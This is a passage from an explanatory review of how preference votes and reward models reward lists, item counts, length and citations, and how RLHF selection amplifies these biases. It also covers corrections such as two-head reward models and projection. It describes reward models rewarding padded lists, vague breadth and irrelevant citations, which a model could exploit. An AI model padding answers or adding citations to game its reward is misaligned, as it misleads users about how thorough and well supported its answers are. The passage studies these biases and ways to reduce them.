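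The weights also do not apply to every kind of answer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

### Whether more items win

Raters who prefer lists don't necessarily prefer longer lists. In the examples about countries and exercise, both answers had the same number of items. If raters like lists only because they are easy to read, training on their choices should teach a model to put its three points on separate lines. It would learn to add two more points only if raters also preferred answers with more items.

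The Chatbot Arena regression comes close to measuring the effect of longer lists, because it counts the items in each answer's lists. But it scales these counts as it does length, dividing the difference between the two answers by their total. Ten items against five gives 0.33, while two against none gives 1. The largest values come from pairs in which only one answer has a list, so the regression's weight for lists mixes the effect of having a list with the effect of having a longer one.

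Bharadwaj and colleagues' test of vagueness comes closest to a controlled experiment. They used 100 questions about research on language processing, 78 of them written by people. One version of each answer briefly covered many aspects of the topic, while the other explained the most relevant aspect in depth at roughly the same length. In the published example, the broad version covers eight labelled topics, from "Data Utilization" to "Ongoing Challenges", with almost no detail on any of them.

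Reward models chose the broad version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Judge models had the same problem. This appears to reward padding, since a model could raise its score by naming more topics without explaining any of them.

The number of claims and their specificity changed together, so the models may have been responding to how general the wording was rather than to the number of claims. The published example also has labelled topics in one version and prose in the other, so a preference for structure could also have affected their choices. Three of the study's authors served as the human raters for this feature because the questions needed expertise, so the raters knew what the study was about.

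When GPT-4o lengthened an answer under instructions to change nothing else, the majority of human raters preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, while reward models preferred it in 60.1%. So people don't seem to reward extra words themselves, and the large weight on length in Chatbot Arena votes may partly reflect the useful content that longer answers tend to have. If the same holds for list items, raters would reward a fourth item that added information and penalise one that didn't. This is a guess, because an irrelevant item can look like new information in a way that a wordier sentence can't.

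Researchers could easily test this directly by showing raters the Moon list with all five items and again with only the two that explain anything. They could also show the same words divided into three bullets or six, to separate the effect of the number of items from that of the amount of text. None of the studies described here did this, and if anyone else has, the result isn't well known. There is decent evidence that some reward models favour breadth over depth, but no good evidence either way on whether human raters reward the item count itself.

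### The case for lists

Arena defends voters who care about presentation. It wrote in July 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is part of a chat model's job. On this view, the concern should be errors that good presentation hides, and the remedy is to check the claims.

I find this mostly convincing for lists of things the user asked for. Someone who wants five countries can see at a glance that there are five and look up each one. If people choose the list when the content is identical, the simplest explanation is that they find it easier to use.

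The raters in these studies chose the answer they preferred, but they didn't have to find a fact quickly or spot a mistake, so the studies didn't measure whether lists help readers. A study that planted the same error in a list and an equivalent paragraph, then counted how many readers caught it in each, would be much more informative about how well readers catch mistakes than more preference votes.

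Lists could even make it harder to spot irrelevant points when checking an answer. In a paragraph about why the Moon always shows the same face, the sentences have to connect, and "because the Moon is about 384,000 km away" would sound wrong to many readers. A list can include the distance as item five without connecting it to the question.

Extra items also add chances for error. In Arena's audit of real conversations, about 87% of the checkable claims in ordinary chat answers were true. If errors were independent, an answer with five such claims would have about a 50% chance of containing no false ones, and an answer with ten would have about a 25% chance. Errors probably cluster, so the real drop may be smaller. But a voter who doesn't check the claims will see only that the ten-claim answer covers more.

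## How the number of citations affects preference

Evidence on whether people prefer answers with more citations is mixed. Ordinary users of search chatbots tended to choose the answer with more citations, while researchers judging scientific answers tended to choose the one with fewer, at least after adjusting for length and content. Voters who can't tell whether an answer's claims are true could check them by following the citations, but many readers never open citations and may simply take them as a sign of thoroughness.

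### Votes by ordinary users

Between March and May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on Search Arena, which began as a tab on the Chatbot Arena site for models that search the web. They added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as LMSYS had done with formatting, and estimated a weight of 0.209. If two equally strong models differ by one standard deviation in citations, the one with more should win about 55% of the time. The weight for length was 0.334, so the same difference in length should give the longer answer a win rate of about 58%.

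They then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. They took roughly 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and had a Gemini model split the answers into claims, each paired with the page it cited. They downloaded more than 20,000 pages for 780 conversations, and the model labelled each page as supporting its claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. In the regression, supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

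Suppose two answers both say that a museum opens at nine, but one links to the museum's opening hours and the other to an article about the building's architecture. Going by these weights, the second link would help its answer almost as much as the first.

This result is worrying, but the check has several weaknesses. People validated only a subset of the labels. If the downloaded copy of a page lacked the relevant passage, the Gemini model would have labeled a good citation irrelevant, and such errors make the two weights look more alike than they are. Miroyan and colleagues also dropped samples with pages they couldn't retrieve. Finally, answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of every kind, so both weights may partly reflect how much an answer covers.

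The "irrelevant" category also included some subtle failures. Miroyan and colleagues found examples of models citing loosely related pages or stating an inference that went slightly beyond the source. A voter would have to read the page closely to notice.

The number of citations may also reflect how much source material a model had. Perplexity's sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to use more search results and 57.6% at the medium setting. With more results, it cited more pages but also had more material to write from. As with formatting, the regression can't fully separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the extra material.

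Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse with voters, with a weight of −0.071, while those that cited technical sites, blogs or social media did slightly better. Citation count mattered most when users asked for analysis and had no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, perhaps because people can judge instructions by whether they look workable. The site also randomly showed citations in either a standard style or the provider's own, and the style made no significant difference.

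### Votes by researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. For each question, both models got the same 30 passages from papers and had to answer in plain text. A second expert who judged the same pair of answers agreed with the first 82% of the time.

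Zhao and colleagues estimated a weight of only 0.039 for citation count, which gives the answer with more citations about a 51% chance of winning. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones −0.154. So the researchers who voted seem to have penalised bad citations, while Search Arena's voters did not. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together and used a different model to label them.

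Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons. They also used 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of scientific questions for which 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Besides counting citations, they measured how widely each answer spread them across sources:

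$$\text{diversity} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites one paper six times has a diversity of 0. If it cites three papers twice each, its diversity is 1.58, and if it cites six different papers, 2.58.

Hou and colleagues estimated the effects with a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average effect but allows it to differ by subject, type of question and pair of answering models. An ordinary regression would usually estimate a single effect of an extra citation for chemistry and history alike. The mixed-effects model also pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average, so a handful of odd votes in one subject can't have much influence. The researchers also adjusted for the length of each answer and for how much of its content was missing from its rival. They used a much simpler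 version of the model for ResearchQA because it had so few comparisons.

The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when the difference between the two answers rises by one standard deviation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| More diverse sources | +1.8 (+0.1 to +3.5) | +11.7 (+5.3 to +18.0) |
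| More mismatches with the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (−3.4 to +1.0) | +21.4 (+13.9 to +29.0) |

A mismatch is an inline citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. The result suggests that experts would penalise a reference list padded with unused sources. But only a minority of the answers had mismatches, and answers with careless reference lists may also have other faults that the regression doesn't include.

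The ResearchQA estimate for citation count is also uncertain, because its interval barely excludes zero. SciArena provides better evidence on citation count, but only ResearchQA provides evidence on mismatches.

### Why the votes point in different directions

Neither study randomly assigned the number of citations, and both report their results as correlations. The researchers and the ordinary users also differed in several ways, so any explanation has to be tentative.

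The estimated effect of citation count depends on what else the analysis controls for. Zhao and colleagues found a small positive weight for citation count in SciArena, while Hou and colleagues found a negative effect in votes from the same platform. Hou and colleagues left out ties and answers without citations, so the two sets of votes differed somewhat, but they also adjusted for length, content and source diversity together. The Search Arena weight of 0.209 appears to come from a regression that didn't include length, and longer answers have room for more citations.

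After adjusting for diversity, having more citations largely means citing the same papers again. For example, an answer that cites papers A, B and C once each has the same diversity as one that cites each of them four times. The negative effect may therefore show that researchers dislike repeated citations, which clutter the text, rather than additional sources.

Adding a new source usually raises both citation count and diversity. If each rose by one standard deviation, the estimates imply a loss of about 1.8 points in SciArena and a gain of about 5.2 in ResearchQA. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that Hou and colleagues' results don't rule out a reward for longer reference lists.

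Expertise is the most natural explanation for why the two groups treated irrelevant citations differently. A researcher may recognise a paper's authors and know, without opening it, that it's about something else. Training may have helped too. The Search Arena votes were probably noisier, since outside experts agreed with users' choices only 68% of the time. But random voting would push the weights towards zero, so it can't explain the large positive weight on irrelevant citations there.

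Access to the sources is a less convincing explanation, because both the researchers and Search Arena's users could open the cited sources. The two groups may have differed in how often they did so, but neither study reports that.

The kind of question doesn't explain much either. Most SciArena questions were requests to explain a concept, the state of a field or its open challenges. These seem closer to analysis than to practical guidance, and citations helped most with analysis in Search Arena, so one would expect more citations to help in SciArena too.

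The difference in the sources available to the models may matter more. A longer reference list could result from a better search in Search Arena, but not in SciArena, which gave both models the same passages.

The Search Arena votes are public, so someone could apply Hou and colleagues' model to them. If the positive effect of citation count disappeared, the model's controls would explain most of the disagreement. A better test would show people the same answer with three citations and with nine, and separately vary whether the extra citations are relevant.

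### How judge models treat citations

Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same comparisons. Three were general chat models, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was trained specifically to judge answers. The models could read the answers but couldn't open the sources. These are the results on SciArena, again in percentage points per standard deviation, with an asterisk where the estimate isn't significantly different from zero.

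| Judge | More citations | More diverse sources | Longer answer | More content the rival lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | −3.5 | +1.8 | −1.2* | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.1 | +7.5 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.4* | +5.2 | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | −0.4* | +6.2 | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | −12.8 | +7.0 | 0.0* | +9.2 |

All four judges rewarded diverse sources more than the researchers did, but they differed greatly on citation count. Training on Skywork-Critic's labels would strongly discourage a model from repeating citations, while training on Gemma's would discourage it little or not at all. The three chat models also rewarded length, which the researchers did not. Telling the judges to ignore length changed no more than about 3% of their decisions.

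On ResearchQA, no judge significantly penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. Lack of access to the sources can't explain this, because a judge can tell from the answer alone that, for example, citation 7 has no entry in the list.

The judges did react when Hou and colleagues altered the reference list. In this experiment, they changed the list of one randomly chosen answer in each pair, leaving its text and citation numbers alone, and measured how much less often the judges chose it. They tried four changes:

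- replacing publication years with future ones
- replacing them with wrong years from the past
- shuffling the words in each title
- swapping the links between entries

The first three changes lowered the altered answer's chance of winning by 5.9 to 20.1 points, depending on the judge and the change. Swapping the links lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. But a link to the wrong paper may be the most harmful of the four changes for a reader who wants to check a claim.

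Every judge also penalised wrong past years more than future ones, even though a future year is an obvious error. The penalty therefore didn't depend only on how clearly false a citation was. The past years may have made the sources look out of date.

Because these changes affected only the reference list, the experiment, unlike the regressions, provides causal evidence about the judges. It shows that damaging the references can reduce an answer's votes. But it didn't test an invented reference with a plausible title, year and link, the most important case for fabrication. A judge that can't open links can check such a reference against little more than its own memory of the literature.

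### Whether citations raise trust

If citations alone make people trust an answer more, that could help explain the Search Arena votes. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report the largest experiment on this, with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. They showed participants answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on public affairs, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Some participants saw the answers with reference links and others saw them without.

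In Li and Aral's experiment, references significantly increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Whether the references were valid or were hallucinated or broken made no difference to either measure. People shown references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, which suggests that not everyone ignored the links.

References raised trust more among people without a college degree and those who had not worked in technology. That fits the idea that expertise makes people harder to impress, although having a college degree doesn't make someone an expert in the subject of a question. References raised trust significantly on only three of the nine questions, which were about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI. The other six included questions about vaccines and climate change.

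A smaller trial varied the number of citations directly. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions each and rate their trust in GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10. Each person saw no citations, one or five. Average trust was 7.73 with none, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't significant.

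Most of the gain came from the first citation. This may not carry over to preference votes, because nobody in the trial saw two answers side by side. Five citations can look much better than one in a direct comparison, even if either number would seem adequate alone. The answers were also no more than three sentences long, and one source may be enough for an answer that short.

For some participants, Ding and colleagues replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions. In their regression, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations, which is small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates. Ding and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the increase in trust held for random citations. They also treat ten ratings from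 one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

Li and Aral's evidence on invalid references is stronger, but the two experiments tested different things. Ding and colleagues used random links, which might lead from a question about cooking to a page about football, and anyone who saw the address could notice the mismatch. Li and Aral tested hallucinated references, which can look relevant to the question.

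Participants in Ding and colleagues' trial checked a citation, by moving their mouse over it, in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and they gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked answers they already doubted. Of those shown five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those shown one. More citations may encourage checking, but the mouse is also more likely to touch one of five citations by accident.

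Experiments provide good evidence that adding references can raise trust in an answer without improving it, but the evidence that adding more references raises trust further is much weaker. Trust also differs from preference, since someone might trust an answer with a source and still prefer a livelier one without a source.

### Which statements people want cited

People may want a citation for some sentences and find one useless for others. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. The sentences came from eight groups, based on problems Wikipedia editors had flagged, such as vague wording or an unsourced medical claim. After removing broken sentences, they had 2,596 pairs, judged by 402 people.

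People chose medical sentences over every other group, between 57% and 76% of the time. They chose sentences with numbers 62% of the time. They chose sentences that named a person only 52% of the time, so the paper's statement that people typically want citations for sentences naming a person seems too strong.

None of the 11 language models in the study made the same choice as people more than 63% of the time. The models tended to pick sentences with numbers less often than people did. Most of them picked sentences that editors had tagged "Citation needed" more often than people did. Llama 70B chose these 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people. Ando and Harada attribute this to the many Wikipedia pages in the models' training data, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the data.

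The low agreement is hard to interpret, since only one person judged each pair. If two people would agree only 65% of the time, a model that agrees with one of them 63% of the time is doing well.

Ando and Harada then trained five models with DPO on about 1,200 of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The models' agreement with people rose by an average of 5.8% relative to their starting levels. Llama 1B gained the most, 11.8%, but it had started at chance, so its agreement rose from about 50% to 56%. Llama 3B and Mistral Large gained 9% to 10%. Mistral Small hardly changed, and Llama 70B's agreement fell 1.6%.

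This is some evidence that a model can learn from preference labels which statements people want cited, at least if it hasn't already learned this. But the models only had to choose between two sentences. The test didn't measure where they put citations in their own answers, how many they used or whether the sources were real. People also had to pick one sentence from each pair, so they couldn't indicate that they wanted citations on both or neither.

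## How a preference for form passes into reward models and answers

A preference for lists can change many of a model's answers even if it matters only when answers are otherwise close in quality. In the online methods described earlier, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then favours the highest-scoring answer, often by contrasting it with the lowest-scoring one, so a small difference in score can greatly change which answers the model learns from.

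### How selection enlarges a preference

Suppose a model writes a list 40% of the time, its lists and its prose are equally good, and the reward model always gives a list the higher score. The best of five answers is prose only if all five are prose, so the chance that it is a list is

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

If the model learned to copy the winning answers exactly, lists would rise from 40% of its answers to 92% in one round, and to nearly all in the next.

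Real reward models also respond to content. Suppose instead that answer quality follows a bell curve, and that being a list adds half a standard deviation to the score. A list then beats a prose answer 64% of the time, a fairly mild preference. The table shows how often the winner and loser would be lists under two ways of choosing a training pair.

| Training pair | Winner is a list | Loser is a list |
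|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 47% | 33% |
| Best and worst of five | 54% | 27% |

Taking the extremes doubles the gap from 13 to 27 percentage points, although the reward model is the same in both rows.

Selection also enlarges differences in quality, so the selected answers have better content too. But format is easier to change than content, and training can only reinforce what the model already produces, which often includes lists but almost never includes facts it hasn't learned.

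The example exaggerates the effect of selection by assuming that the model has a 40% chance of using a list on every prompt. If the model always used a list for 40% of prompts and never for the rest, the five answers to each prompt would have the same form, and selection couldn't change the share of lists. Real models seem to be somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, write 256 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On prompts from UltraFeedback, the share of answers with a list rose only from 53.3% to 60.1%, even though they had deliberately biased the reward model towards lists.

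### How little data it takes

To bias a reward model toward lists, Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, from which they had removed answers containing the formatting under study. A reward model trained on these pairs was neutral about lists. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that one had its list formatting removed, and always labelled the one with the list as the winner. The experiments date from 2024, and all the reward models were versions of Llama-3-8B.

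| List-favouring pairs added | Share of the data | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | 79.5% |

Most of the effect came from the first hundred pairs. After that, the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance, because each feature had only 200 test pairs. Bold text needed more examples. A hundred pairs raised the preference for it only from 57.5% to 61%, but 500 raised it to 88%.

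These added pairs had an unusually strong influence because their two answers had the same content, so only the form could explain the label. The rest of the data also contained no lists that could lose a comparison. In an ordinary dataset, lists win some comparisons and lose others, so a few hundred pairs that slightly favour them would presumably have much less effect. Zhang and colleagues also built the test pairs the same way as the added ones, which made the preference easy to detect. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a bias from very little consistent evidence, but not that 0.7% of careless labels would do the same.

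### From the reward model to the assistant

Zhang and colleagues next used four of these reward models to train assistants. One was the neutral model from the filtered data, and the other three were biased towards lists, bold text or both. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train it on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. This is offline DPO, because the model wrote all the answers before training began.

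All four assistants used more lists and more bold text than before, including the one trained with the filtered reward model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing formatted examples from the reward model's training data isn't enough to prevent this increase.

That may be right, but the filtered reward model may instead have chosen lists for their content. It was neutral when two answers had the same content, but Llama's five answers to a prompt differed in content, and the ones with lists may have been more complete. A reward model with no preference for lists as such would then still choose them. The experiment didn't compare the quality of the lists with that of the prose answers to the same prompts, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

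A second experiment compared offline DPO with online DPO and PPO. It started from a version of Llama-3-8B that had been trained only on example answers and used far fewer lists. The reward model was biased towards both lists and bold text. Offline DPO used all 60,000 prompts in one round, while online DPO split them into three rounds of 20,000, with the current model generating new answers for each. The last column gives the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval.

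| Training | Answers with a list | Answers with bold | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0% | 0.4% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 44.8% | 4.2% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 46.9% | 22.7% | 28.8% |
| Online DPO | 55.6% | 26.9% | 33.1% |

After its first round, online DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with three times as many pairs. Offline DPO keeps learning from the starting model's answers, so adding more pairs soon has little effect. Each new round of online DPO samples from a model that already writes more lists, so the highest-scoring answers are even more likely to be lists.

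Zhang and colleagues say that PPO also produced more bias than offline DPO. The difference is clear for bold but only two points for lists. They also fixed the strength of the constraint on drift at 0.1 for DPO but started it at 0.01 for PPO.

A bigger problem is that the paper reports no run from this starting model using a reward model without the added bias, so the table can't show how much of the rise in lists came from that bias. It does include two models that other teams trained from the same starting point, with reward models that nobody had deliberately biased. Lists appeared in 48.7% of answers from the model trained with online DPO and 57.4% from the one trained with PPO. Ordinary preference data was apparently enough to roughly double the use of lists, and the added pairs may have made little difference.

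The win rates from GPT-4's judgments rose as lists became more common. But those rates are adjusted only for length, and GPT-4 also favors answers with lists, so part of the increase may come from formatting rather than better answers.

All these figures record whether an answer has a list, but not how many items the list contains. A model that had begun to write more lists of three would look the same as one that had begun to pad its lists to ten. The experiments are therefore good evidence that preference training can make lists more common, but they provide no evidence about its effect on their length.

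### How a format can inherit a high score

A reward model can also favour a format that never beat another format in its training comparisons. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to both scores in a comparison. The model can therefore score all answers to one prompt high and all answers to another low without penalty. This would be harmless if the constant depended only on the prompt. But the model scores the prompt and answer together, and if every answer to a request for a technology article is a technology article, the constant can become attached to that format. An answer in the same format may then get the constant under a different kind of prompt too.

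In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored an answer written as a technology article slightly higher (−3.01) than a real advertisement (−3.15). After Wang and colleagues' correction, the advertisement scored higher, at −4.19 against −5.76 for the article. The uncorrected model didn't rank technology articles highly for every prompt, however. When another prompt asked for a journal entry about the stars, it ranked the technology article last of five.

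Their formats are kinds of writing, such as advertisements and poems, but the same thing could happen with lists. Nearly all answers to "name five countries" are lists, so comparing them doesn't show whether a list is better than a sentence. The reward model may then give lists a high score in general, even on a question that needs one sentence. Nobody seems to have tested this for lists, but a reward model could come to overvalue them this way even if no rater did.

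The correction adds a small output layer that reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of its answers, *C*. The reward model trains on the usual loss plus a penalty

$$\eta\left[(r_{\text{chosen}} - C)^2 + (r_{\text{rejected}} - C)^2\right]$$

where η sets its strength, and reinforcement learning then uses *r* − *C* as the reward. The subtraction can't change which of two answers to the same prompt ranks higher, because it takes the same number from both. Any change in the rankings must come from the penalty, which discourages the model from giving whole groups of answers extreme scores.

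The correction lowered the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat from 89.7% to 74.0% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A version that also corrected for length reached 88.2%, and the assistant trained on it scored 3.67 on a test of conversation, against 3.09 for the assistant trained on the ordinary reward model. These were weak reward models, based on Llama 2. Even the uncorrected one scored only 31.3% on safety, where guessing would give 50%, so it is hard to know how well the results apply to better ones.

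### Giving form its own score

The simplest way to stop a model from drifting towards a rewarded form is to raise β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried this for length in *ODIN*. A larger β stopped answers from growing too long, but the assistant also stayed close to its starting point and won fewer comparisons. Subtracting a penalty for each extra token worked better, though it added another setting to tune.

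Their preferred solution was a reward model with two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to formatting. Write *r*<sub>Q</sub> for the quality score and *r*<sub>F</sub> for the form score. During training, the two together have to explain the rater's choice:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big([r_Q + r_F]_{\text{chosen}} - [r_Q + r_F]_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

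A second loss pushes everything related to form into the form score:

$$L_{\text{corr}} = |\rho(r_Q, c)| - \rho(r_F, c)$$

Here *c* is a count of the formatting in each answer, such as its number of list markers, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The correlation loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with the count and the form score correlates perfectly with it. Training minimises the ranking loss plus a small multiple of the correlation loss.

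Only the quality score should then serve as the reward. Zhang and colleagues write that they kept the form score, but this must be a slip. Their loss makes that score rise with the amount of formatting, so keeping it would have produced a strong preference for lists, but their results show almost none. *ODIN* clearly keeps the quality head and discards the other.

Formatting is harder to handle than length because many answers have none. No correlation can be measured in a batch without bold text, and the estimate is very noisy when only one answer has it. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped pairs by whether they contained the formatting and skipped the correlation loss for batches without it. The table compares this method with deleting every pair in which an answer had a list or bold text. Accuracy is the average over RewardBench's four categories.

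| Reward model | List version preferred | Bold version preferred | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.5% |
| Two heads, with grouping | 53.0% | 50.5% | 85.7% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 52.5% | 49.0% | 78.4% |

Deletion removed the preference just as well, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at everything else. The two-head model lost no accuracy on average. The grouping was necessary, because correcting for bold without it lowered accuracy to between 73% and 76%, depending on the strength of the correction.

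The accuracy figures don't show whether the corrected model undervalues lists where they are useful, as in assembly instructions. Before testing, Zhang and colleagues removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had a list or bold text, because the labels might have been biased. That was sensible, but those pairs could have shown whether this happens.

A preference of 53% also isn't obviously the right target. When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave people two versions of an answer with the same content, the majority chose the structured one about nine times out of ten. A reward model that scores the two versions nearly equally no longer reflects its users' preference. A developer might accept that to keep an assistant from overusing lists, but this would be a decision about what users should get as well as the correction of an error.

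Zhang and colleagues used the corrected model to re-rank existing chat models, which moved several Llama models down and Claude and GPT-4 up, but they didn't train an assistant with it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained assistants with a reward model corrected for length. At any given length, these assistants won more comparisons than those trained with an ordinary reward model. A similar correction for lists would probably reduce an assistant's use of them, but this would need testing.

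### Training on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the reward model's training data but not its design. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. For lists, this produces pairs in which the preferred answer has no list and the rejected one does. They mixed these pairs with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena and trained existing reward models further on the combined data.

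Average miscalibration, the rate of disagreement with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while RewardBench accuracy barely changed. But the average combines opposite results for different features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

For lists, the correction made agreement with people worse, raising miscalibration from 12.6% to 17.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the reward models already preferred structure about as often as people did, so there was no excess to remove. The new pairs made this result likely because the list was always in the losing answer. The model could therefore lower its loss by learning that lists are bad, instead of the intended lesson that a list doesn't make up for a poor answer. Adding pairs in which a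 list deserved to win, or ties between two versions of the same answer, might avoid this.

The result for vagueness is more relevant to padding, because the vague answers, like padded lists, named many topics without explaining them. Counterexamples removed much of the reward model's disagreement with people over vague answers. The method therefore seems useful where a reward model favors a feature more than people do, and harmful where it doesn't.

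Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model FsfairX before and after other researchers trained it further on OffsetBias, the dataset made to counter several biases of judge models, but not formatting bias. The model's preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. This may be because a model that can no longer rely on one shortcut relies more on others that also help predict the labels.

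### Biases in newer reward models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained reward models on more carefully selected data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five of these newer reward models, including the top scorer on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. They didn't test lists or item counts, but their results on length show what can happen when developers correct for a feature of form.

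One test used school mathematics problems, for which an answer can be longer without becoming wrong. Each problem had a correct solution of about 170 words, a wrong one of about the same length, and a correct one padded to about 480 words. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one was padded. An older model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

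All five models also scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer carried the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This could encourage padding, because a model that finds only three of five requested items must either admit the shortfall or pad the list, and a reward model that penalizes doubt might also penalize the admission. This connection is a guess, since Fein and colleagues didn't test such answers and "there are only three" can be a confident statement.

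Their correction works on a finished reward model. The model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and its last layer converts these into a score. To find the direction that represents length, Fein and colleagues average *h* over many long answers and over many short ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction *p*, they replace *h* with

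$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, this removes the component of *h* along *p*, so that component can no longer affect the score. The method needs no retraining and only a few examples. In the older model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

They also tested selection directly by having reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. Selecting from many answers amplifies small biases, so this test is more relevant than accuracy on fixed pairs. Among answers to the same problem, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

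The same method failed for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement with the user made the reward models less likely to accept the user's wrong answers, but also less likely to accept the right ones. The reward models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models, and Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction could not correct this either.

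A list has obvious surface marks, so a reward model probably has a direction for lists that one could find and remove. But whether a list helps depends on the question, much as agreeing with the user is good only if the user is right. Removing the direction would remove the useful preference for numbered assembly steps along with the unhelpful preference for a numbered explanation of the Moon's rotation.

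### Checklists and extra items

Many developers now score open-ended answers with rubrics, which should weaken the effect of form on scores, since a criterion such as "explains that the Moon turns once per orbit" has nothing to do with layout. The nearest evidence comes from ArmoRM, the reward model that scores several qualities separately and was neutral on lists but strongly favoured bold. Zhang and colleagues report that a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained using ArmoRM used bold in 90.9% of its answers, compared with 86.9% for the original, and lists in 76.3%, compared with 79.4%. These changes are small but consistent with ArmoRM's preferences.

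ArmoRM scores general qualities, whereas a rubric often names specific points that an answer should contain. Such a rubric could encourage extra items even if the judge model doesn't favor lists. The assistant answers without seeing the rubric, so it has to guess which points will count. Suppose each criterion is worth one point, and an extra item has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion that the answer has missed. If irrelevant items aren't penalized, adding the item raises the expected score by 0.2 points, and so does each further item with the same chance.

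A deduction for irrelevant items would change the incentive. If an extra item has probability *q* of earning a point and otherwise costs *d* points, adding it pays only when

$$q > (1-q)\,d$$

When *q* is 20%, adding the item lowers the expected score if the deduction is more than 0.25 points. With a deduction of a full point, adding an item raises the expected score only if the item is more likely than not to count. A rubric could therefore encourage or discourage padding, depending on whether it includes such a deduction and whether the judge model applies it reliably.

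## Sources of formatting habits other than raters

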